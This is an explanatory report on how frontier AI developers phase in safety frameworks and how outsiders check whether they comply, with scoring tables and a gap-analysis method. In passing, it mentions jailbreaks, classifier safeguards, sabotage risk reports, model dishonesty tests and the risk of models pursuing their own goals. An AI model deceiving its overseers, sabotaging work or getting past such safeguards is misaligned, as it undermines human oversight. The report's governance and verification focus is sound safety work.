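# Phased adoption and outside review of safety frameworks at AI developers

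## What is an AI safety framework, and what does it mean to comply with one?

An AI safety framework is a document in which a developer of highly capable AI systems sets out how it will handle their most severe risks. The developer names the dangers it will test for, the level of ability it will treat as dangerous, and the protections it will put in place when a model reaches that level. Anthropic's framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework. Most frameworks cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that act on their own, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a February 2026 survey of the evidence.

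AI developers began voluntarily publishing safety frameworks in 2023. They tend to bring the frameworks into force in stages, and some have let outsiders check parts of their work. Legislators in California and regulators in the European Union now rely on the frameworks. None of this does much good unless companies follow their frameworks, and defining what counts as following them takes some care.

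### From a test to a decision

Under most frameworks, the developer tests a model for a dangerous ability. If the model has it, it has crossed a capability threshold, and the developer must add stronger safeguards. Someone at the company then decides whether to proceed.

OpenAI's rules on biological and chemical weapons show how a framework ties safeguards to a model's capabilities. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, quotes the rules in its comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024, updated December 2025). A model reaches the threshold that OpenAI calls High if it can give meaningful help to a novice, meaning anyone with a basic technical background, in creating a known threat. The baseline is what the same person could have done with the tools of 2021. OpenAI must then have security controls while it develops the model, and protections against misuse before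 it deploys the model. At a further threshold, Critical, a model could, for example, enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat. OpenAI must then have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

The last step, deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable, is the least strictly defined. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes the usual procedure as assessing the model's abilities and its safeguards, after which the developer makes this decision. The decision depends on where and how the company will deploy the model and on the wider risk landscape. A reviewer can more easily establish that someone made the decision, and perhaps that the right person made it, than that it was correct.

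METR looked for nine elements in the twelve frameworks that existed in December 2025:

| Element | Frameworks that contained it |
|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Security for model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) | 11 |
| Safeguards on the use of a deployed model | 12 |
| Conditions for halting a deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests that try to draw out a model's full abilities | 7 |
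| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 |
| Accountability, internal or external | 12 |
| A procedure for updates | 12 |

Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA had no capability thresholds, so the chain fits their documents poorly. The standard for inclusion in the table was also low, because METR counted stated intentions under accountability. Six of the twelve developers have since issued new versions.

### Who has published one

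Anthropic published the first AI safety framework in September 2023. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish one, and four more joined them later. Twelve companies have published one: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. This number has not changed for some time. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collected every retrievable public version up to July 2026 and found the same twelve publishers.

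According to METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, eight signatories were missing from that group in December 2025. Six had published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing practices and Samsung had published a framework for on-device AI, but METR counted neither.

Twelve developers have published safety frameworks, and some have more than one. OpenAI added a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, and Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. When Anthropic rewrote the Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, it moved its commitments on security audits into the compliance framework, and Zhu found no mention of the connection in the company's account of the revision. Anyone assessing whether a developer complies must therefore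 first specify which document and which version they mean.

### Why it is hard to see whether a developer complies

Few people can observe how a company applies its safety framework, even though anyone can read the document. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes an information gap between the staff who implement a framework and nearly everyone else. Those who lack this information include customers, rival developers, governments and the public, as well as many insiders, including senior managers, board members and employees who work on other projects. A director who approves a framework may have only the safety team's account of how it was then applied.

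*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that public information about developers' tests rarely gives the precise conditions or lets a reader tell whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. Some of the secrecy is legitimate, since a detailed account of how a model could help with a biological weapon might help someone build one. Companies also use some models only internally, so tests of public products don't cover them. The people who sign off on a model's safety are employed by a company that wants to launch it, and the paper describes internal pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or approve a model early.

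Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) observe in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on California's AI law, that AI companies, rather than governments, hold much of the relevant technical expertise. The law therefore lets them design their own safeguards and gives public bodies some power to verify the companies' claims.

There is some reason to want verification. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites a study in which AI companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly. They did best on marking the origin of AI-generated content, for instance with watermarks, and worst on securing model weights. The low security score may partly reflect a lack of evidence rather than weak security, because outsiders can look for a watermark in a product but cannot inspect a company's servers.

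### Five ways to check one commitment

Suppose a developer writes this into its framework: once a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, the developer will not release it until a filter blocks dangerous biology questions, and it will test the filter every month. Several kinds of check could apply to this commitment, and they would produce different findings.

A **model evaluation** is a test of what an AI system can do or tends to do. An evaluator might ask a model a thousand dangerous questions and find that its filter blocks 990 of them. The result is useful, but it does not show that the filter was running on the day of release, or that the company has tested it every month since.

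Those are matters for a **compliance review**, in which a reviewer assesses whether the developer follows its own framework. The reviewer would look up the release date, the date on which the filter went live and the record of each monthly test. If there was no test in March, the developer has broken its commitment, however well the filter works. (The method of such a review, from the choice of documents to the final grading, is a subject in itself.)

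In an **adequacy review**, the reviewer assumes the developer will keep the commitment and asks whether that would keep the risk acceptably low. It might not if a patient attacker could get past the filter by splitting a question into harmless parts, if a month between tests is too long, or if the threshold is so high that a dangerous model would fall below it. Homewood and colleagues distinguish this from a compliance review. The distinction is useful because a developer can pass one review and fail the other.

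An **audit** is a more formal review against set criteria, often required by law. If a law required monthly filter tests, an auditor might examine the same records as the compliance reviewer, but would follow a standard procedure and check them against a rule that the developer did not write. Homewood and colleagues note that audits typically give a higher level of assurance than reviews.

**Certification** ends in a certificate that an organisation meets a published standard. Anthropic holds one for ISO 27001, an international standard for information security. A customer can learn something from it about how the company manages information security, but nothing about a biology filter.

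Writers in the field use "audit", "assurance" and "assessment" inconsistently. Brundage and colleagues use "frontier AI auditing" for both verifying a company's claims and evaluating its practices against outside standards, so their audits cover compliance and much of adequacy. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses "audit" only for the examination of the technology and "assurance" for the wider exercise. The Frontier Model Forum prefers "third-party assessment", and its report on the practice covers outside checks on a developer's tests and safety arguments but not broader auditing or regulatory compliance. A company that announces it has passed an external assessment could mean almost any of these things, so it helps to find out what the assessor examined and what they compared it with.

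### Full compliance with a weak framework

Until June 2026, xAI's framework required a model's rate of dishonest answers to be below 50% on MASK, a test of whether a model will lie under pressure, before the model could be deployed. Anyone with access to the model could check this criterion, but it was easy to satisfy, since a model that lied in 49% of cases would have met it. Zhu records that xAI then replaced the threshold with general criteria for judging whether each risk is acceptable. An outsider would struggle to say whether xAI had complied with the new criteria.

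Safety frameworks are often vaguely worded. If a framework says only that a developer "may" do something, the developer complies whether or not it does it. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria and gave low marks, which they say may be natural in such a young field. Their more serious criticism is that many commitments are too vague for a reader to predict what a company will decide, or to determine afterwards whether it kept its word.

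A developer can also commit a trivial breach of a demanding framework. If the developer with the biology filter runs its March test on 2 April, it has broken its commitment, but almost certainly nobody is less safe. A simple tally of breaches would absurdly rank this company below one that had made no commitments. Reviewers therefore have to judge how much each breach matters. A clean compliance result is also hard to interpret until someone has asked whether the framework is any good.

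### Phased adoption and gradual release

Phased adoption means that a developer puts its safety framework into force in steps. Some commitments apply from a given date, some apply only once a model crosses a threshold, and some start as published goals. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a framework of this kind.

Phased adoption of a framework is different from gradual release of a model, in which a company gives a new model to a few testers, then to paying customers, then to everyone. A company can release a model gradually while half of its framework is not yet in force, or release it to everyone on one day with every safeguard in place. People confuse the two partly because restricted access can itself be a safeguard under a framework.

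Compliance is harder to judge when a framework is phased in. Until a commitment's date arrives or its threshold is reached, the developer has neither kept nor broken it. If a reviewer finds no breaches in the first year, the reason may be that few commitments were due yet.

### Compliance that lasts

Lasting compliance means continuing to follow a framework after the review is over, under commercial pressure and through revisions of the framework. One good review cannot establish it. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the surrounding software. They want auditors to state the conditions under which a finding holds, and the finding to lapse when those conditions fail. Homewood and colleagues cite research in which employees improved their performance when they expected an audit.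 They rightly count this in favour of reviews, but it also means that a company may perform better than usual during a single announced review. A series of reviews, at least yearly and with extra ones after a major release or a serious incident, would provide better evidence.

Checking whether a developer meets its deadlines is an easier way to gather evidence of compliance. If a developer has promised to publish a risk assessment by June, anyone can check in July whether it did. This works only for commitments with a date and a result that outsiders can see. A report published on time may still be poor, but repeated missed deadlines would be informative.

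Revisions are harder to follow. Zhu compared successive versions of seven developers' frameworks, commitment by commitment. The developers had changed 306 existing commitments in substance, and 230 of these (75%) had been weakened, removed or moved to another document. Where developers published their own account of the changes, it failed to identify 64% of all material changes clearly, or 30% if naming the general area of a change counts. These figures are less certain than they look, because language models assisted with the first coding and carried out the reliability checks, and no second person coded the texts independently. The re-checks still found a tendency towards weakening.

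A developer can turn a breach into compliance by revising its framework, without changing its conduct. Microsoft's first framework committed it to discussing possible improvements every six months, and in February 2026 it changed this to every twelve. A company that held one such discussion a year would have violated the old commitment but would satisfy the new one. A reviewer with only the current version would correctly report full compliance, so reviewers who want to know whether compliance lasts need the earlier versions too. A weaker commitment is not always worse, because the developer may have learned that a test was useless.

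The most telling evidence of compliance comes from commitments that are hard to keep. A developer whose models stay far below every threshold can comply without sacrificing anything, so its record is weak evidence of how it would behave if a model crossed one. A test might show that a model has crossed a threshold a few weeks before its planned launch, when a competitor has just released its own model. If the developer then delays the launch until the safeguards are ready, and an outside reviewer can confirm the dates from internal records, that episode is better evidence than several years of reviews in which complying required no sacrifice.

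## How do developers phase in a safety framework?

Most developers phase in their safety frameworks using a mix of dates, capability thresholds and published goals. Anthropic has used all three since 2023 and keeps a public log of its revisions, so its framework is the easiest to follow from stage to stage.

### By date

The simplest method is to announce a framework and implement it later. Google DeepMind, for example, published the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and aimed to implement it by early 2025, which it expected to be well before the risks materialised. If that forecast had been wrong, a dangerous model could have arrived before the framework was implemented. Google DeepMind issued a second version in February 2025 and a third in September 2025.

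A few days after that first announcement, the companies at the AI Seoul Summit signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish their frameworks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The deadline applied to publication, so a company could meet it with a document describing safeguards it had not yet built.

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 as a beta version, signaling that readers should expect changes. The framework rated models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas of risk. OpenAI would deploy a model only if its risk after safeguards was medium or below, and would continue developing one only if that risk was high or below. In April 2025, OpenAI issued a second version with only two levels, High and Critical.

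A calendar deadline isn't tied to what models can do, so a company may finish its safeguards long before it needs them or months too late.

### By capability threshold

A developer can instead tie each stage to a capability threshold, so it doesn't have to predict what year a model will reach it. The developer builds the safeguards while its models are still below the threshold and puts them into effect when a model reaches it.

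Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force from 19 September 2023, set out a series of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI, describes Anthropic's commitment to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level.

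This method depends on warning time. If a test detects a dangerous ability only once a model has it, the developer has no time left to prepare. Anthropic therefore wanted a buffer in its tests, so that they would trigger a warning while a model was still a factor of six below the threshold in effective compute. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the algorithms. A year later, Anthropic admitted that its techniques could not predict such a buffer with confidence, and that in one area it had not designed its tests to establish one.

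Version 2.0, from October 2024, dropped the figure. It required Anthropic to make an affirmative case that each model was far enough from the thresholds. Anthropic also had to repeat its full assessment whenever effective compute had grown fourfold, or after six months of improvements made to a model after its initial training. The earlier interval was three months.

With version 2.0, Anthropic published a description of the safeguards it planned for the next level, ASL-3, and labelled the plans non-binding. Against misuse it wanted four layers:

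- access controls suited to different groups of users
- classifiers, which are AI models that screen questions and answers as they pass through
- slower monitoring for closer analysis
- a rapid response to new jailbreaks, which are ways of tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions

The plans against theft of model weights were longer. Several people would have to approve access to the weights, company computers would run only approved software, and security staff would plant fake weights as bait for intruders. Many of the security measures were already in place.

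Anthropic activated the ASL-3 protections on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, about twenty months after version 1.0 and seven months after the published plan. It had not established that the model had crossed the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but unlike with earlier models, it could not rule this out, so it applied the protections as a precaution. This is good evidence that setting a threshold can lead a developer to build safeguards before anyone is sure they are needed.

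Other developers define their stages similarly. In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on a virtual computer, as High in biology and chemistry without definite evidence that it had reached that level, much as Anthropic had done with Claude Opus 4.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels and runs early-warning tests meant to flag a model before it reaches one. Under the September 2025 version of its framework, once a model has reached certain levels, the company reviews the case for the model's safety before an external launch. The company extended this review to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

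Under its first framework, from February 2025, Meta would release a model if the remaining risk was moderate, hold it back until safeguards reduced the risk if it was high, and stop developing it if the risk was critical. xAI published a draft in February 2025 and a full version that August, with numerical limits such as its former 50% ceiling on dishonest answers.

### By published goals

Anthropic's next threshold, AI R&D-4, was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Once a model crossed it, Anthropic had to write an affirmative case identifying the risks from the model pursuing goals of its own and explaining how it had reduced them. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that a crossing was becoming harder to rule out with confidence and that its assessments were more subjective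 than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised when it launched its previous model.

Two weeks later Anthropic replaced that threshold, along with much of the rest of the policy. Anthropic (2026) said the rewrite was meant to reinforce what had worked over two years and improve the rest. The main change came from an argument about competition. Anthropic had previously committed to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its rivals did, but *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

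Anthropic separated the plans it expects to carry out regardless of what other developers do from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. The recommendations now include security strong enough to stop theft by a hostile state, roughly the fourth of five levels defined by the research organisation RAND.

Anthropic had issued nine versions of the policy by July 2026:

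| Version | In force from | What Anthropic changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Introduced safety levels and the commitment to pause |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Separated capability thresholds from required safeguards; lengthened the interval between full assessments |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Added a threshold for help to state weapons programmes; split the AI research threshold in two |
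| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Narrowed the list of insiders that ASL-3 security must stop |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Dropped the commitment to pause; introduced the Frontier Safety Roadmap and Risk Reports |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clarified the new AI research threshold |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board, more power over external review |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
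| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Revised the AI research threshold again; changed the scope of Risk Reports |

Some stages now depend on what competitors do. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its most capable models, it will delay them until it can strongly argue that it has contained catastrophic risk or until it loses its lead. If all competitors at that level have strong safety measures, it will delay until it matches those measures. If only one has a markedly better safeguard at a comparable cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but may not delay. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) concedes that the company will often lack the information to know whether these scenarios apply. Some of these commitments may never take effect.

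Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists its own goals with target dates. The policy describes these goals as "not hard commitments". Anthropic grades its own progress, logs its changes, and gives the board, the trust and all full-time employees an unredacted copy. It hopes the public dates will act as a "forcing function" that gets departments with competing priorities to cooperate. It also promises to "strive to avoid" lowering a goal simply because it cannot meet it.

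At the latest update, on 19 October 2026, Anthropic reported the following:

| Goal | Target date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Write a report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Completed on 29 March |
| Start one to three "moonshot" security projects | 1 April 2026 | Completed by 2 April |
| Publish policy proposals for managing AI risks | 1 July 2026 | Completed by 8 July |
| Deliver first results from two moonshot projects | 30 September 2026 (15 May for part of the first) | "Broadly achieved" |
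| Check Claude's training and behaviour against its Constitution | 1 October 2026 | Retired on 19 October |
| Find jailbreaks better than outside participants do | 1 January 2027 | Completed on 6 October 2026 |
| Automate investigations of attacks | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Record and monitor all critical AI development | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Propose how governments can support embedded evaluators | 15 December 2026 | Open, added in October |
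| Publish policy options on the pace of AI development, or explain why not | 15 January 2027 | Open, added in October |
| Achieve most of a long list of security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Open |

The goal on jailbreaks has the best evidence. Anthropic pays outsiders to find jailbreaks through a bug bounty, and in February it set a target of matching or beating their combined efforts. It built an automated system and tested it on eight questions and three generations of classifiers that the outsiders had also attacked. The system matched the best human submission in one of the 24 combinations and beat it in the other 23. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks or months. Stating the target in advance makes the result more credible, although Anthropic also ran and judged the comparison.

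Anthropic graded its moonshot projects more generously. *Previous goals*, its archive of the earlier wording, lets readers compare the plans with the results. One project was a small mock-up of a research environment under extreme security, including physical security. Anthropic built prototypes and an inventory of the controls it would need, but it put little effort into the physical side and still judged that it had broadly achieved the substance of the goal. It had also moved the first deadline from 15 May to 30 September to work on more urgent security improvements. It announced the change ten days before the original date and gave reasons that seem sensible.

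The retired goal is a harder case. Claude's Constitution sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave. Anthropic had kept the public copy up to date and made the Constitution a core part of its assessments. It had also checked a sample of training data against the Constitution, but reasonably stopped doing so routinely because the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed. Anthropic also admitted, without giving a reason, that it had tested its arguments about the model's alignment less extensively than it had intended. It then retired the whole goal eighteen days after the target date. Readers of the archive can see that Anthropic met the goal only in part, but because the official status is "retired", a simple count of missed goals would leave it out.

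### When the threshold arrives before the goals

Anthropic planned to finish most of these goals by the time AI could dramatically accelerate research, which it thought plausible as soon as early 2027. Under version 3.4, a model crosses the relevant threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also considers the threshold met if it observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate and automated research is plausibly a substantial cause.

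Doubling the rate means fitting two years of ordinary progress into one. If computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient in an ordinary year, effective compute grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. In a year at double speed, it would grow by a factor of 9 × 9 = 81, rather than 18.

Anthropic revised this definition in April and July 2026. The July revision excluded the case in which AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors keep overall progress constant. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that on 10 November, Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold by itself.

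The announcement came before the target date for recording and monitoring all critical AI development. The policy also lists this goal among its measures for the threshold, but it sets no date by which Anthropic must complete them, so an unfinished measure is not a breach. A developer can use goals to describe a later stage in detail without specifying whether that stage must be complete before the threshold is reached.

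Outside reviewers may also disagree with a developer about when its models crossed a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR had seen extensive non-public data, so better access doesn't necessarily settle when a stage begins.

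### The case for phasing and the case against

The practical reason for phasing in a safety framework is that safeguards take time to build. If Anthropic had required ASL-3 protections on the first day of its policy, it would have been in breach for twenty months. If it had promised only what it already did, the policy would have given nobody a reason to build anything. Anthropic says the policy helped push the ASL-3 work forward. According to Williams and Freund, Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0 of the policy, stresses how much effort the ASL-3 work took and claims that the highest of RAND's security levels isn't currently possible.

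A critic can accept all of this and still reply that the model should wait until the safeguards are ready. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy seemed to promise that. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called the policy a "public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protections. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) answers that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He accepts that readers could easily have thought Anthropic was "binding [itself] to the mast". Williams and Freund agree that a footnote had always made the commitment conditional, but add that Anthropic failed to correct people who thought it was binding.

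Immature tests are another reason to leave later stages open. Anthropic could not measure its sixfold buffer, and by February 2026 it could not confidently say that a model was below a threshold. A precise rule written years ahead may address the wrong ability or require the wrong safeguard. In version 3.0, Anthropic therefore stopped listing controls for future levels and instead recommended that developers make a "strong argument" that the risk is contained.

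The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the company also decides what counts as a good argument. He sympathises with the difficulty of knowing every red line in advance, but thinks it a bad sign if a developer cannot name any. Anthropic answers that outside bodies, preferably under national regulation, should eventually judge such arguments. For now, it requires outside review only in limited circumstances, so the criticism still has considerable force.

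Supporters of phasing also point out that developers learn what works from early versions. In its first year, Anthropic found that testing every three months led its teams to favour frequent tests over thorough ones. It also finished one round three days late. It then lengthened the interval to six months, which may well have improved the tests. Critics can reply that such lessons tend to reduce the demands on the company that draws them. Anthropic drew two general lessons, that its policy needed more flexibility and that it needed to track its compliance better, and only the second made the policy more demanding.

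The most serious objection to phasing is that a developer can rewrite a later stage before it takes effect. Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard on 14 May 2025, eight days before it activated the protections. The only attackers the earlier version had excluded were highly sophisticated insiders working for a hostile state. The new one excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic said that the biological danger came from large numbers of people gaining unguarded access, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft. That may be right, but because of the timing, Anthropic never had to meet the wider standard in practice.

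Anthropic also removed the AI R&D-4 threshold, two weeks after saying that it was becoming difficult to rule out. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic no longer commits to the affirmative case this threshold would have required, although it recommends something similar to the industry and may include some of the analysis in its Risk Reports.

Williams and Freund nonetheless came to view version 3.0 more favourably. They argue that Anthropic had three options. It could have honoured its commitment to pause and fallen behind. It could have kept the commitment but used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to understate the extra risk from its models. Or it could have openly dropped the commitment and added new forms of transparency, which they think was the best option. They also point out that Anthropic did not lower the protections already in place.

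The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. In November 2026, under the new rules, the company did declare a threshold met, which fits this argument. But the declaration also had lighter consequences, because it no longer obliged the company to stop.

Williams and Freund argue that a pause would have been a credible signal of danger, and that a report which calls the risk unacceptable while justifying a release will not have the same effect. They also worry that other developers will weaken their own commitments without adopting the new reports and goals. They describe Anthropic as grading its own homework, because it still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

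In arguing for dropping the commitment, they assume that a company will rarely slow down if doing so means falling behind. Some recent evidence bears on this assumption. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that the risk depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back when something looks wrong. The Standard's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* (2026), a Reuters report, describes several voluntary steps by his company, including a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, in the initial training of its next model to improve its safeguards. Anthropic will also wait fourteen days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on later ones.

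Amodei said the delay was proactive and that no incident had prompted it. The delay shows that a developer can hold back a model without a binding commitment to do so. Anthropic will decide for itself whether its progress by January is satisfactory, and will extend the delay if it isn't.

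## How does a gap analysis find what is missing?

A gap analysis compares, item by item, what a developer does or promises to do with what a framework, standard or law requires. It produces a list of what is missing, in order of importance, with a person responsible for fixing each gap. Developers can run one on themselves before a reviewer arrives, and outsiders can run one on a published framework without access to the company.

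### The procedure

The analyst first chooses what to compare the developer against. This can be the developer's own framework, a law, an international standard or the best practice of its competitors, and the choice largely determines which gaps the analyst finds. A developer that has promised little may have no gaps when compared with its own framework but dozens when compared with the practices of the nuclear industry.

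The analyst then splits the yardstick into separate requirements, each of which a developer could meet or miss independently of the others. The commitment of the invented developer with the biology filter, for example, contains at least four requirements:

- the company defines which questions are dangerous
- the filter blocks them
- the filter was running before the release
- someone tests it every month

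An analyst who kept these together would have to give a vague "partly" to a company that built the filter and never tested it. (A reviewer needs each requirement turned into a control, which takes further work.)

The next step is to collect evidence. For the filter, this might be the release log, the monthly test results and an interview with the engineer who runs the tests. A written policy shows only what the company intended, so dated records are needed as evidence that somebody did it. Questionnaires are quick, but the answers depend on what the respondent knows and is willing to admit.

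Software can now do part of this work. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026) presents a system that uses questionnaire answers about an AI product to identify gaps against the EU's AI Act and recommend fixes in order of priority. It links each recommendation to the answer and the legal provision behind it, so a person can check the reasoning. On 41 expert-style test cases from nine AI systems, it scored 0.831 out of 1 for identifying the type of gap, on a measure that penalises both missed gaps and false alarms. About 87% of its top five recommendations were correct. The test was small. The system also relies on the questionnaire, so it would probably miss a gap that the company had concealed or not noticed.

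The analyst rates each requirement as met, partial or absent. A company that ran eleven of its twelve monthly tests and one that ran a single test would both get a "partial", so the written reason for a rating is often more useful than the rating. A framework with phased adoption also needs a fourth rating, "not yet due".

Ranking the gaps requires estimating how much harm each one could allow, how likely that harm is, and whether another safeguard would catch the failure. The easiest gap to fix may not be the most serious. Some repairs also have to wait for others. For example, nobody can test the filter properly until someone has defined what counts as a dangerous question.

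The company then assigns each gap an owner and a deadline. The owner should be a named person with the authority and budget to close the gap, and the deadline should fall before the company needs the missing safeguard, for instance before its next release. After the deadline, someone other than the owner should collect fresh evidence and rate the requirement again. The company has to repeat the full gap analysis from time to time.

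### A worked score

Suppose the developer with the biology filter splits its framework into 20 requirements. It meets 12, partly meets 5 and has nothing in place for the other 3. If a partly met requirement earns half credit, the developer's score is (12 + 5 × 0.5) ÷ 20, or 72.5%.

Four of the requirements are critical, because a failure in any of them could contribute directly to a catastrophe. The developer has a working filter, so it meets one. It has skipped some of the monthly tests, and it restricts access to the model's weights without recording who uses them, so it partly meets two more. It has no procedure for withdrawing the model if the filter fails. If critical requirements count triple, the sum changes:

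| Requirements | Met | Partial | Absent | Points for each | Points earned | Points available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 ordinary | 11 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 12.5 | 16 |
| 4 critical | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| All 20 | 12 | 5 | 3 | | 18.5 | 28 |

The weighted score is 18.5 ÷ 28, or about 66%. On the critical requirements alone, the developer scores 50%.

Weighting helps, but a director who saw only the 66% would still not know that the company had no way to withdraw a dangerous model. A manager whose bonus depended on the score would also have a reason to leave that gap open. Fixing all five ordinary gaps and none of the critical ones would raise the weighted score to 79%, while writing the withdrawal procedure and fixing nothing else would raise it to only 77%.

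The total also depends on choices unrelated to safety. An analyst who split one of the 12 met requirements into five would raise the original score from 72.5% to 77%. If the analyst instead left out the three absent requirements because they were not yet due, the score would be 85%. Two scores are comparable only if the analysts split, weighted and excluded requirements in the same way.

A simple remedy is to report each critical requirement separately and call the result satisfactory only if the developer meets them all. The total can still help track one company over time if the method stays the same.

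Averaging can hide gaps in real scorecards too. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published by a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, seven experts graded nine companies in six areas. Anthropic ranked first overall, with a B+ for sharing information but a D+ for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI systems more capable than people. A simple average of its six grades falls about midway between a C+ and a B-, so a reader who saw only the average would not know that Anthropic was weakest in the area with the highest stakes.

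### What the published frameworks lack

The December 2025 study by Stelling and colleagues is a large-scale gap analysis of published frameworks. They compared the frameworks with an ideal one that borrows from aviation, nuclear power and finance, and that they describe as aspirational. They split this ideal into 65 weighted criteria in four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the company's decisions. One criterion is whether the company states the maximum risk it will accept in each area.

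The researchers scored each criterion 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%, where 0% meant that the framework did not mention the subject and 100% meant that its treatment of the subject could hardly be better. A promise that the company "will" do something scored higher than a statement that it "may". One researcher made the first pass on three of the groups and another on governance, and two more checked the scores for consistency. The twelve developers received 780 scores in total. The researchers published the quotations and reasoning behind every score, so readers who disagree with one can work out why.

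Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. G42, a technology group in the United Arab Emirates, came third with 24%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%. Low scores were likely because the criteria were demanding, so the comparisons between developers are more informative than the distance from 100%.

Stelling and colleagues calculated that an imaginary developer that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. It would score 75% in governance, against a median of 20%, but only 39% in risk analysis, against 17%. They suggest this is because other industries have long had risk committees and internal auditors that AI developers could adopt, while nobody may yet know how to measure some of the risks from AI. This distinction helps in ranking gaps, because a company can close some by copying a competitor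 but can close others only through research.

The 54% is not proof of what is practical, though. Developers outside the leading five had the top score on 16 of the 65 criteria, and Stelling and colleagues note that such companies may face less pressure to keep their promises.

Auditing is a good example of how uneven the frameworks are. The study's main text reports scores for eight developers on both internal and external audit:

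| Developer | Whole framework | Internal audit | External audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | 24% | 25% | 90% |
| Anthropic | 34% | 25% | 75% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 0% | 50% |
| Cohere | 8% | 0% | 25% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 50% | 10% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Meta | 21% | 0% | 10% |
| xAI | 16% | 10% | 10% |

The other four, Amazon, Magic, Naver and NVIDIA, scored 0% for internal audit.

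G42 scored 90% because it committed to annual external audits of whether it complies with its framework, and to outside advice on its models' capabilities and safeguards. Anthropic committed to a third-party compliance review about once a year, but limited it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so the review would not cover adequacy. OpenAI required outside checks of its security and safeguards, but did not commit to an audit of whether it followed its framework as a whole.

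These figures rate commitments, so G42's 90% is not evidence that any audit has taken place. SaferAI, which produced the study, had also helped write G42's framework. It disclosed this, and readers can check the score against the published reasoning, but an independent scorer would have been preferable. Anthropic's scores apply to version 2.2 of its policy, not to the February 2026 rewrite.

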